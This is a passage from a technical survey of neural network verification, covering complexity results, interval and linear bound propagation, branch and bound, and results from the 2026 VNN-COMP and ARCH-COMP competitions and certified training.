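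Adding hidden layers also makes verification harder. Complexity theorists sort problems that are probably not fixed-parameter tractable into levels W[1], W[2] and so on, each at least as hard as the one before. Froese and colleagues proved that verification with k hidden layers is at least as hard as every problem in W[k]. In their proof, the network's inputs encode which variables are true, the first hidden layer decodes them, and the later layers evaluate a formula with k alternating levels of "and" and "or".

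Verification is NP-hard even with a single input if the depth is unlimited. Froese and colleagues show this by packing several inputs into the digits of one number and using extra layers to unpack them. For a fixed number of inputs, the exponent in the running time must grow in proportion to the depth, again assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

| Limited | Unlimited | Difficulty of verification |
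|---|---|---|
| Width 1, one input | Depth | Polynomial |
| Width 4, one input | Depth | NP-complete |
| One input | Width and depth | NP-complete |
| One hidden layer | Width and number of inputs | NP-complete |
| Number of inputs d and hidden layers k | Width | Polynomial, about n^(kd) |

### A deep network that stays polynomial

Some network designs can be verified in polynomial time even though their depth can grow. In *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, Ferlez and Shoukry studied controllers in the form used by their program AReN, which is a maximum of minimums of K affine functions. The network is affine wherever the ranking of these functions stays the same. At most K(K − 1)/2 hyperplanes separate such regions, so for a fixed number of inputs the number of regions is polynomial in K, regardless of the depth of the minimums and maximums.

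With 115 affine functions and two inputs, checking one condition in each of the 21 million possible regions would take six hours at 1,000 linear programs per second. With five inputs, there could be 10^17 regions, and the same check would take about three million years.

Ferlez and Shoukry also apply the method to a linear system controlled by such a network. Within each region, the next state is an affine function of the current one, so a linear program can check whether the next state stays inside a given safe set. If it does in every region, the system remains in the set forever. Their method therefore avoids the step limit that makes general loops hard, provided the engineer can find a suitable set.

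They warn, however, that converting another network to this form may make it much larger. A deep network needs only 20 neurons to produce the sawtooth made by ten tents, but this form must include an affine function for each of the sawtooth's 1,024 pieces. Verification time is polynomial in the size of the converted network, but that size grows exponentially with the number of tents.

### Approximate answers

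Allowing some error in the answer does not generally make verification easy. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) showed how to translate verification queries into the question of how large a network's output can be. They cite an earlier result that this question stays NP-complete when the answer may be wrong by a small ε.

Estimating a network's maximum output to within a constant factor, however large, is still NP-hard, even for one hidden layer. If a method always returned a value between a millionth of the true maximum and the true maximum, its answer would show whether the maximum was positive, which is already NP-hard to decide. Bournez and colleagues proved a similar result for networks of width 4. For formulas with 800 clauses, their method produces networks whose minimum output is either 0 or close to 100, and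 telling such cases apart is NP-hard in general.

Another approach is to bound the network's slope. If the slope never exceeds λ, a disturbance of size r to the input changes the output by at most λr. But Froese and colleagues showed that calculating the maximum slope exactly is NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer, and that estimating it within any constant factor is NP-hard for networks with two hidden layers.

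Tolerating errors does help with smooth activations. Isac and colleagues considered networks that can combine ReLU with the sigmoid, the hyperbolic tangent and a logarithmic version of ReLU. An algorithm can verify all of these networks exactly if and only if an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses addition, multiplication and the exponential function. Tarski asked in the 1950s whether such a decision algorithm exists, and the question was still open when they wrote.

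Bournez and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the verifier a margin δ. The verifier must report danger if some output comes within δ of the forbidden set, and safety if every output stays more than 2δ away. In between, either answer is acceptable. This version is decidable for the sigmoid, the hyperbolic tangent and most other common activations, but NP-complete for networks of width 6 or more.

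A verifier can still be sound and always efficient if it is allowed to stop without an answer. Unless P = NP, any such verifier will fail to prove that some safe networks are safe.

### Why a smaller network can be harder to check

All of these hardness results describe the worst case. They show that no algorithm is likely to be fast on every network of a given kind, but the networks in the proofs encode formulas, graphs or computer programs, and a trained policy may be very different from them. Similarly, 3-SAT is NP-complete, yet programs routinely solve large formulas from hardware design. Bournez and colleagues note that in experiments, depth tends to be the main factor in how much computation complete verifiers need, as expected from their theorems. They add that the theorems alone do not explain how verifiers perform on trained networks.

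The number of neurons is also a poor guide to how hard a particular check is. The sawtooth with 1,024 pieces takes 20 neurons in a deep network and 1,024 in one with a single hidden layer, yet a verifier that examines every piece solves 1,024 linear programs in both cases. If all 1,000 neurons in a network stay active over the allowed inputs, the network is affine there and one linear program is enough. By contrast, 24 neurons in a single layer can divide a plane into 301 regions.

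The number of neurons that are unstable over the inputs under study matters more than the network's size. If u neurons are unstable, a verifier has to solve at most 2^u linear programs, whatever the network's width, depth and number of inputs. This limit is about a million for 20 unstable neurons and about 10^18 for 60.

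## How verifiers work and what sizes they can handle

Practical verifiers rarely need to examine every combination of unstable neurons. They first calculate rough bounds on the network's output, which takes far less computation. If the bounds exclude every forbidden output, the proof is complete. If not, they split the problem into smaller ones and calculate tighter bounds for each.

### Interval bounds

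The simplest method calculates a lowest and a highest possible value for every neuron, one layer at a time. Take the absolute value, which two neurons compute exactly:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Suppose a network computes |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the task is to prove that |x| is at most 1.5 when x lies between −1 and 1. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each neuron outputs a number between 0 and 1. Adding the two intervals gives a range from 0 to 2, which is too wide to prove the claim. Interval bounds treat the two neurons as independent, so they include the case where both output 1. That case is impossible because the first neuron outputs 1 only at x = 1 and the second only at x = −1.

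Splitting the problem at x = 0 solves this. For x from 0 to 1, the first neuron outputs between 0 and 1 and the second outputs 0, so their sum is between 0 and 1. For x from -1 to 0, the neurons swap roles and the sum has the same range. The exact range is therefore 0 to 1.

### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation keeps track of how each neuron depends on the input. If a neuron's weighted sum z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, two straight lines enclose its output:

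αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The slope α of the lower line can be any number from 0 to 1. The region between the lines contains all the values that the ReLU can take and some that it can't, so the bounds are safe but may be loose.

For the absolute value, l is −1 and u is 1, so the upper lines are (x + 1)/2 and (−x + 1)/2. The x terms cancel when the lines are added, leaving 1, so linear bounds prove that |x| is at most 1 without any split. In a deeper network, the verifier substitutes these inequalities backwards, one layer at a time, until linear functions of the input bound the output.

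With slope α for the first neuron and β for the second, the lower bound on |x| is (α − β)x. Equal slopes give the exact minimum of 0, while slopes of 1 and 0 give a looser bound of −1. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to tighten its bounds. It won the 2026 competition described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

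For some functions, no choice of slopes is good enough. The function

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1/2) − 2 ReLU(−x − 1/2)

has two teeth of height 1/2 between −1 and 1. All four neurons are unstable, and the best upper bound that the lines can give is 1. For x from 0 to 1, though, f is just x − 2 ReLU(x − 1/2). A slope of 1/2 for the remaining unstable neuron then gives f(x) ≤ x − (x − 1/2) = 1/2, which is exact.

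### Branch and bound

Branch and bound looks for such splits automatically:

1. The verifier calculates bounds for the whole problem and stops if they prove the property.
2. If they do not, it splits the problem in two. It can cut the range of one input, or assume that a certain unstable neuron is active in one part and inactive in the other.
3. It repeats this for each part until it has proved the property for all of them or found a real counterexample.

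The verifier needs to split the two-tooth function into only two parts, even though four unstable neurons have 16 on-off patterns, because each successful bound rules out a whole group of patterns. The method is complete for ReLU networks because the verifier can keep splitting until no neuron is unstable, but this may take exponentially many parts.

Splitting input ranges works well when there are few inputs. Halving the ranges of five inputs gives 32 boxes, while halving those of the 3,072 colour values in a small image would give 2^3072. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, can split the inputs of small networks and the neurons of larger ones.

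### How width and depth lengthen the search

A wider layer has more neurons that may be unstable, and each unstable neuron can double the number of parts. One VNN-COMP 2026 benchmark came with a measurement of this effect. Its proposer trained three pairs of image classifiers with the same seven-layer design, one wider than the other in each pair. α,β-CROWN then checked each network on 10,000 test images, with up to 1,000 seconds per image to determine whether a small change to the pixels could alter the classification. The table shows how often it ran out of time.

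| Images and largest change per pixel | Standard network | Wider network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 658 | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 134 | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 236 | 401 |

The wider network had roughly twice as many timeouts as the narrower one in the first pair, the same number in the second, and 70% more in the third. The networks in each pair also had different weights, because each was trained separately.

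Timeouts can also make a network look less robust than it is. In the first pair, α,β-CROWN certified 66.0% of the images for the standard network and 60.3% for the wider one. But the wider network had 7.8 percentage points more timeouts, which is more than the 5.7-point difference in certified images.

Depth causes a different problem. Each layer's bounds are computed from the bounds of the layer before, so loose bounds can get looser with every layer. In the chain of tents that produces the sawtooth, with an input between 0 and 1, interval bounds place the output of one tent between −2 and 2, of two tents between −6 and 4, and of three between −14 and 8. The upper bound doubles with each tent and reaches 1,024 after ten, although the true output never exceeds 1.

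Loose bounds also make stable neurons look unstable. Only ten of the 20 neurons in the ten-tent network are unstable, but with interval bounds 19 appear to be. Linear bounds with a slope of 1/2 give the exact range at every layer of this network, but in most networks linear bounds also loosen with depth.

VNN-COMP 2026 has no similar measurement for depth alone. Its two CIFAR-100 networks, for example, differ in both width and depth. Another benchmark, ReluSplitter, rewrites existing networks so that some stable neurons become unstable while every output stays the same. It includes both original and rewritten networks. The two best tools solved all 120 instances, but others solved fewer than half.

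### Collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft

The best-known test case for verifiers is ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its original design chose each manoeuvre from a table of scores. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) explains that this table was too large for existing aircraft computers and describes neural networks trained to approximate it. Splitting the table into smaller ones, with a small network for each, made running a network as fast as looking up a score. In simulation, the networks performed as well as the table.

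The version used to test verifiers has 45 networks, each with six hidden layers of 50 neurons. The five inputs describe the positions, directions and speeds of the two aircraft. The five outputs are scores for the possible advisories, such as a left turn or "clear of conflict", and the system issues the one with the lowest score. Each network has 13,305 parameters, so all 45 fit in about 2.4 megabytes at four bytes per parameter.

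An engineer can check a table one entry at a time, but a network also gives an output for every input between the entries. Researchers therefore wrote ten properties that the networks must satisfy. One is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 4 · 45 + 6 = 186 instances.

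In *Reluplex* (2017), which also proved ReLU verification NP-complete, Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced a verifier and tested it on these networks. Earlier solvers of this kind split each ReLU into two cases, and *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) points out that the number of combinations quickly became unmanageable. Reluplex delays the splits. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, by letting a ReLU's input and output be temporarily inconsistent and then correcting them.

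For example, suppose the solver must check whether |x| can reach 1.5. Let a and b be the outputs of the two neurons. The solver might start with x = 0 and a = b = 0.75, which add up to 1.5. But a should be ReLU(0) = 0. Changing x to 0.75 corrects a, but then b should be 0. Changing x to −0.75 corrects b, but then a should be 0. To avoid repeating this forever, the solver splits the problem into two cases. If x is at least 0, then b is 0 and a is at most 1, so the sum cannot reach 1.5. The same argument works for negative x.

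In larger networks, many ReLUs never need a split. According to *DeepSafe* (2017), Reluplex can often disregard many of the ReLU constraints, which cause most of the difficulty. Reluplex handled networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could. Even so, verifying the ACAS Xu instances originally took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

In 2026, verifiers had 116 seconds for each of the same 186 instances. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT, solved all of them. One of the hardest instances took them 12.9, 18.1 and 13.1 seconds, respectively, and most of the other instances took a few seconds or less. Hardware may explain part of the improvement, since all three tools ran on machines with a graphics processor (GPU).

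Splitting was essential. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that searches for counterexamples and calculates linear bounds but never splits, proved only 54 of the 139 instances in which the property holds.

In the other 47 instances, the verifiers found inputs for which the network violates the property. Each of these inputs produces a single bad score or advisory. Whether that could lead to a collision depends on what the aircraft do next, which these properties do not cover.

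### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers have held VNN-COMP every year since 2020. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and running out of time earns nothing. The time limits within a benchmark normally add up to at most six hours. Teams choose one of three equally priced cloud computers, and most chose one with 32 virtual processors, 128 GB of memory and a GPU with 24 GB.

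Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and each benchmark was worth up to 100 points. α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 out of 2,400 points, and had also won the previous year (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Vibecheck came second with 2,279 points. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, mostly running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model. PyRAT came third with 1,814. The leading tools combine bound propagation on a GPU with branch and bound.

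The table shows a selection of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Network | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU (drone stability) | Fully connected | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| Cersyve (control safety) | Fully connected, with skip connections | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 of 12 |
| SafeNLP (text classification) | 1 hidden layer of 128 | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 6 hidden layers of 50 | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
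| SAT ReLU (logical formulas) | 1 hidden layer | 100–35,000 | 2–100 | 100 of 100 |
| ViT (images) | Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| CORA (images) | 7 hidden layers of 250 | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 152 of 180 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | Convolutional, 19–21 layers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| TLLVerifyBench | Maximum of minimums | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
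| VGGNet-16 (images) | Convolutional | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

In total, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 instances, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in 1,182. It gave one incorrect result and left 208 instances unsolved, 205 of them in seven image-recognition benchmarks.

The SAT ReLU benchmark turns random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables into neural networks, using nearly the same translation as the proof that verification is NP-complete. Four tools solved all 100 instances, so networks built from an NP-complete problem can be easy to verify in practice.

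The competition's organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no similar way to check a claim that a network is safe. On the ViT benchmark, the tool ACT reported that all 200 instances were safe, while α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of them safe. Nobody produced a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. But the benchmark's creators had removed most of the instances with known counterexamples, which makes false claims of safety hard to detect. On other benchmarks, ACT gave ten incorrect results. Ladner and colleagues list proofs that another program can check as a long-term goal for the competition.

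### Why parameter counts mislead

VGGNet-16 has 138 million parameters, about 500,000 times as many as the LSNC-ReLU network. Yet four tools proved at least 15 of the 18 VGGNet-16 instances, while only two tools proved any of the 68 LSNC-ReLU instances in which the property holds. PyRAT, for example, proved 15 VGGNet-16 instances and no LSNC-ReLU instances.

The difference comes from what the tools had to prove. The VGGNet-16 properties concern small changes to one photograph, in some cases to only a single pixel. Within such a small region, most neurons never switch between active and inactive, so the network is close to affine. Each proof applies only to that photograph and that kind of change.

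The LSNC-ReLU properties cover large sets of states. The network combines a policy for a drone, a learned model of how the drone moves and a function that measures how far it is from the target. The verifier must show that the policy brings the drone closer from every state in a ring around the target, including states that rarely occur. Many neurons can switch between active and inactive across such a region.

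Cersyve covers tasks with two to six state variables and requires its properties to hold throughout a bounded state space. Three tools solved all 12 instances. SuperSimple found the six counterexamples but could not prove any of the six safe instances using linear bounds without splitting.

Success on image networks therefore does not show that verifiers can handle policies with millions of parameters. The TLLVerifyBench networks have up to 67 million parameters, and verifiers checked them over a whole square of inputs. But these networks take only two input variables, and their maximum-of-minimums form limits how many linear pieces they can have.

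### Policies in a closed loop

VNN-COMP mostly tests networks in isolation, while a separate event, ARCH-COMP, has a category for policies that run together with their environment. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed on the category's 12 benchmarks. None of the policies in these benchmarks has more than a thousand neurons or more than five hidden layers.

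The tools start from a set of initial states and calculate, for each step, a set that contains every state the system could be in. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the policy is safe for the period studied. The table gives the time in seconds that three of the tools took on some of the benchmarks, all on the same server.

| Task | State variables | Hidden layers | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
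|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 of 20 | 50 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Steering a simple car | 4 | 1 of 500 | 50 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Turning a rigid body | 6 | 3 of 64 | 30 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 of 64 | 30 | 412 | 135 | no proof |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 of 64 | 30 | 2.3 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 of 64 | 50 | 33 | 3,466 | no proof |
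| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 of 256 | 40 | no proof | no proof | no proof |

The two navigation policies have the same width and depth and must avoid the same obstacle. The second was trained on sets of nearby states instead of single points, which made it less sensitive to small changes. CORA verified it about 180 times faster than the first. Since the networks are the same size, the speedup came from the difference in their weights.

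The difficulty of verifying the quadrotor depends heavily on the size of the set of initial states. Each of its six positions and velocities can start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. CROWN-Reach divided this set into 1,024 parts and took almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only after each range was shrunk by a factor of 100, which reduced the set's volume to a trillionth of the original.

One benchmark tests VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that advises a pilot to climb or descend, in a closed loop. VerticalCAS consists of nine networks, each with five hidden layers of 20 neurons. The task is to determine whether an aircraft that starts out descending comes too close to another within ten seconds. CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that the system is safe for initial descents of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second if the pilot always chooses the middle permitted acceleration, and found violations at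 25.5 and 28.5. With the worst permitted acceleration at every step, only the slowest descent is safe. These proofs cover only part of the full benchmark, which allows the pilot to choose a different acceleration at each step.

The result can also depend on how the tool models the control loop. In the single pendulum benchmark, the policy updates its action every 0.05 seconds, and three tools proved that it meets the requirement. The fourth tool, immrax, assumes the policy reacts continuously, and found that the pendulum misses its target range under that assumption.

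Progress on these benchmarks has been slow. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covers the same 12 tasks, and the tools that returned in 2026 solved essentially the same instances as in 2025. The main improvement was in speed. For example, JuliaReach's time for one double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14.

### How errors build up over steps

The calculated set usually includes some states that the system cannot reach. The next step starts from this enlarged set, so the error can grow even if the policy is steering the system towards its target.

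Suppose the state x lies between −1 and 1, the policy outputs −x/2, and the next state is the sum of the two. The state then halves at every step. But a verifier that uses intervals records only that x is between −1 and 1 and the action is between −1/2 and 1/2. Adding these intervals gives a range of −1.5 to 1.5 for the next state. After ten steps, the calculated range is about −58 to 58, while the true state is always within 0.001 of zero.

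As with the absolute value, the verifier can fix this by keeping the action as a function of the state. Then x − x/2 becomes x/2, and the range shrinks as it should. The ARCH-COMP tools therefore use shapes and formulas that preserve relationships between variables, but these are only approximate for nonlinear systems, so some error remains at every step.

The number of steps can matter more than the size of the network. If each step makes the calculated set 2% too wide, the set is 2.7 times too wide after 50 steps and about 20,000 times too wide after 500. The cart-pole benchmark, in which a cart balances a pole, has only four state variables but covers ten seconds in 500 steps of 0.02 seconds. CORA verified it only after the initial ranges were each cut to 40% of their length, which leaves less than 3% of the original initial set. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this benchmark is difficult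 because its control steps are so frequent.

In the docking benchmark, simulated spacecraft behaved well, but the set CORA calculated grew too large to be useful. The safety rule is also nonlinear, because the speed limit depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. JuliaReach could prove safety after halving the range of initial velocities.

### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Most verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but computers round the result of almost every operation, so the order of operations can change the answer. In standard double precision, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 is slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). The same network may therefore give slightly different outputs on different processors or with different software.

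Rounding matters when an output lies very close to the limit. A verifier may correctly prove that the output never exceeds 1 in exact arithmetic, while the network running on an aircraft outputs slightly more than 1. Rounding inside the verifier can also make its bounds wrong. PyRAT accounts for rounding errors when it runs on an ordinary processor, but many other tools do not offer this guarantee.

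VNN-COMP had to change its rules because of this problem. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the stated limits, so both "safe" and "unsafe" could in principle count as correct for the same instance. In 2026, a counterexample's input had to lie exactly within the allowed set. If the output missed the forbidden set by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received full points, but its answer did not count against tools that had reported the network safe. The organisers calculated every output with one fixed version of the software, and Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that another version might give a different verdict in borderline cases.

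An engineer can allow for rounding by proving a slightly stronger property. If the output must stay below 1 and rounding can change it by at most 0.0001, a proof that the exact output never exceeds 0.999 is enough.

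## What easily verified networks can represent

Verifiers split a problem when their fast bounds are too loose to settle it. The looseness depends on the network as well as the function it computes, so an engineer could try to avoid splitting by choosing a network with tight bounds. This works only if such networks exist for the functions that policies must compute and training can find them.

### Two networks for one function

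Let f(x) be 1 for x up to 0, fall steadily to 0 at x = 1 and stay there. Both of these networks compute it:

n₁(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

n₂(x) = ReLU(1 − ReLU(x))

For x in [0, 2], interval bounds give [0, 2] and [0, 1] for the two neurons of n₁, and therefore [−1, 2] for its output. In n₂, the inner neuron also lies in [0, 2], but the outer ReLU cuts off everything below 0, so the computed output range is [0, 1], which is exact.

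*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) calls the analysis of a network precise if, for every box of inputs, the computed bounds equal the network's true minimum and maximum output. Interval analysis is precise for n₂ but not for n₁.

### Nearly exact interval bounds for every continuous function

In *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019), Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved that interval bounds can always come close to this ideal. For any continuous function f on a closed, bounded set of inputs and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds on every box in the set are within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f. A single point counts as a box, so the theorem includes the classical universal approximation theorem for ReLU networks.

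The proof cuts the range of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2. For each slice, a small network outputs 1 where f is above the slice and 0 where f is below it. The sum of these outputs, each multiplied by δ/2, approximates f. Each slice network ends with the clip 1 − ReLU(1 − s), where s is never negative, so its computed range stays between 0 and 1. A loose bound in one slice can therefore add at most δ/2 to the error. On any box, only two slices near the minimum of f and two near the maximum can have loose bounds, so each end of the full network's computed range is wrong by at most δ.

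Each slice network is a sum of bumps. A bump equals 1 on a box whose corners lie on a grid and drops to 0 just outside it. One bump per grid cell is enough for ordinary approximation, but not for interval analysis, because a box of inputs may cover several cells. Each cell's bump is then 0 somewhere in the box, so interval analysis computes a lower bound of 0 for their sum even if the true sum is 1 throughout. The construction therefore also includes bumps for larger boxes that span many cells.

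This makes the network enormous. For example, a function might have five inputs between 0 and 1 and change by at most 0.1 when every input moves by at most 0.1. With δ = 0.2, the grid has 100,000 cells but about 500 million boxes. With up to ten slices and about 50 neurons per bump, the construction may need more than 200 billion neurons. Baader and colleagues leave open how much smaller such a network could be.

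*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extended the theorem to other activations, including the sigmoid, the hyperbolic tangent and softplus. It also showed that, under standard assumptions of complexity theory, no efficient method can construct these networks in general. For example, the network that encodes a 3-SAT formula has a minimum of 0 if some assignment satisfies the formula and at least 1 otherwise. If a program could quickly convert this network into one with interval bounds accurate to within 0.4, one pass of interval arithmetic would tell the two cases apart and solve 3-SAT. Converting a network into an easily verified one is therefore as hard as verifying it.

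### Why interval bounds cannot be exact

The interval bounds for |x| were twice as large as they should be in the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that no ReLU network for |x| has exact interval bounds on every box.

In the main case of the argument, a network computes |x| as the sum of two continuous terms, g(x) + h(x), and g(−1) differs from g(1). Because g is continuous, it equals the average of g(−1) and g(1) at some point a strictly between −1 and 1. The sum is 1 at both x = −1 and x = 1, so h(−1) and h(1) also differ, and h equals their average at some point b strictly between −1 and 1. These two averages add up to 1. Interval analysis treats the terms as independent, so on the interval from a to b it computes a maximum of at least 1, although |x| is less than 1 there. If neither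 term differs between −1 and 1, the same reasoning applies one layer earlier.

For ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the terms are 0 and 1 at x = −1, and 1 and 0 at x = 1. Each term averages 1/2 over these two inputs, and the first and second terms reach that value at x = 1/2 and x = −1/2 respectively. On the interval [−1/2, 1/2], the true maximum of the sum is 1/2, but the interval bound is 1.

Mirman and colleagues apply the theorem to a classifier whose output must be negative at −2, positive at 0 and negative at 2. The output should keep its sign at every input less than 1 away from each point. The function 1 − |x| does this, but there is no ReLU network for which interval analysis can prove that the signs hold at all those distances.

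This is consistent with the approximation theorem. If the labels only have to hold up to distance 0.99, then 1 − |x| is at least 0.01 away from zero on every input they cover, and a network with interval bounds accurate to within 0.005 is enough. As the distance approaches 1, this margin shrinks to zero, so no single tolerance works for every distance. Networks fail only in this limit, where the bounds would have to be exact, and a safety property that holds with some margin does not need exact bounds.

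The limit is more severe for networks with one hidden layer. Mirman and colleagues consider points spaced 2 apart with alternating labels, where each label must hold for every input within distance α of its point. No such network has an interval proof once there are at least 2/α + 5 points, rounded up (25 for α = 0.1). A network with one hidden layer can still classify all of the points correctly, so the restriction comes entirely from the method of proof.

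### The maximum of two numbers

The triangle relaxation is the tightest relaxation that treats each neuron separately. It uses the same upper line as linear bounds but keeps both lower lines, 0 and z, instead of choosing a single line between them. The three lines form a triangle around the ReLU's graph.

Baader, Müller and colleagues compared which functions each relaxation can handle precisely. The last column of the table includes a later result on multi-neuron relaxations.

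| Relaxation | One input, monotonic | One input, convex | One input, any piecewise-linear | Maximum of two inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | yes | no | no | no |
| Linear bounds with a fixed lower slope | yes | yes | open in 2023 | no |
| Triangle | yes | yes | open in 2023 | no |
| Several neurons together | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A tighter relaxation also gives exact bounds for more ways of writing the same function as a network. For example, |x| equals both ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and x + 2 ReLU(−x). If the relaxation always uses 0 as the lower bound on each ReLU, the first form gives the correct minimum of 0 for x between −1 and 1, but the second gives −1. The triangle relaxation is exact for both. For a convex function with k bends, it is exact for all 2^k ways of choosing which side of each bend activates the neuron.

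With two inputs, even the triangle relaxation fails on a very simple function. The obvious network for the maximum is

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

On the unit square, x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1. At x₁ = x₂ = 1 the difference is 0, and the upper side of the triangle allows the neuron to output 1/2 there. The bound on the maximum is therefore 3/2, although the true value is 1.

Baader and colleagues proved that no other ReLU network avoids this problem. Any finite network has a point on the diagonal x₁ = x₂ around which every neuron either keeps its state or switches exactly on the diagonal. On a small enough square around that point, the switching neurons can be merged into a single ReLU(x₁ − x₂) without loosening the bounds. This leaves the obvious network, since no other weights give the maximum. On a square of side s, its bound is too high by s/2.

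The error shrinks as the square gets smaller, so this theorem doesn't rule out nearly exact bounds either. A more complicated network can confine the error to small squares but can't remove it.

### Relaxing several neurons together

Multi-neuron relaxations also keep track of how the values in a layer depend on one another. For the maximum on the unit square, it is enough to relate the neuron's output to x₂. Since x₁ is at most 1,

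ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂,

and adding x₂ to both sides gives the exact bound of 1. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, show that the same approach gives exact bounds for the maximum of any number of inputs between 0 and 1, by comparing them one at a time.

They also proved that these relaxations have limits. In their example, the first layer maps a square of inputs to a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two line segments that extend its sides to (2, 0) and (0, 2). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, whose minimum on this shape is 1. Any convex set that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the function is 0, so even the tightest convex relaxation of each layer gives a lower bound of at most 0. Multiplying the output by a large enough number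 makes the error arbitrarily large.

Analysing several layers together does not solve this in general. If a relaxation can cover at most a fixed fraction of the layers at once, such as 90%, we can stop it from covering both parts of the example together by inserting enough layers between them that only copy their input. Mao and colleagues checked all their proofs in Lean.

They prove that for every piecewise-linear function and every fixed convex polytope of inputs, some ReLU network has exact multi-neuron bounds. They contrast this with the impossibility result for the triangle relaxation, but that result requires exact bounds on every box, while theirs concerns one fixed set. Their network also clips its output at the true minimum and maximum, which must be known in advance. On a fixed set, clipping makes even interval bounds exact. For example, x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) computes the maximum of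 two inputs. Interval bounds place it between 0 and 2 on the unit square, and clipping at 1 reduces the range to 0 to 1. Multi-neuron relaxations bound this network exactly on every box without clipping, so it better illustrates what those relaxations add.

These relaxations could also reduce the number of parts that branch and bound must split a problem into. Mao and colleagues show that the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation never needs more parts than a single-neuron one in the worst case, and sometimes needs exponentially fewer. But each part takes longer to solve, so the total time may not fall.

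### Training networks to be verifiable

Certified training optimizes weights for both good performance and tight bounds. Standard training reduces the average error on the training examples. Certified training surrounds each example with a small box of inputs and reduces an upper bound on the worst error in the box. Adversarial training instead searches each box for a bad input and trains on it, which makes the network more robust but doesn't prove that it is robust.

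The most successful certified training methods use interval bound propagation (IBP). Many apply it less strictly, because networks with tight interval bounds tend to be less accurate. SABR computes bounds only on a smaller box around an adversarial input, and MTL-IBP minimizes a weighted sum of the adversarial loss and the interval bound on the loss.

The table gives results for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. All the networks have the same seven-layer convolutional design, CNN7. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a complete verifier proves that no permitted pixel change alters the classification. The figures for standard and adversarial training come from *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), and the others come from *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen,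 Shavit and Hoos, 2026).

| Training | Largest change per pixel | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 91.3% | not measured |
| Adversarial | 2/255 | 88.7% | about 0% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 82.0% | 64.1% |
| MTL-IBP | 2/255 | 79.9% | 64.5% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 78.7% | about 0% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 56.1% | 34.3% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 51.0% | 35.4% |

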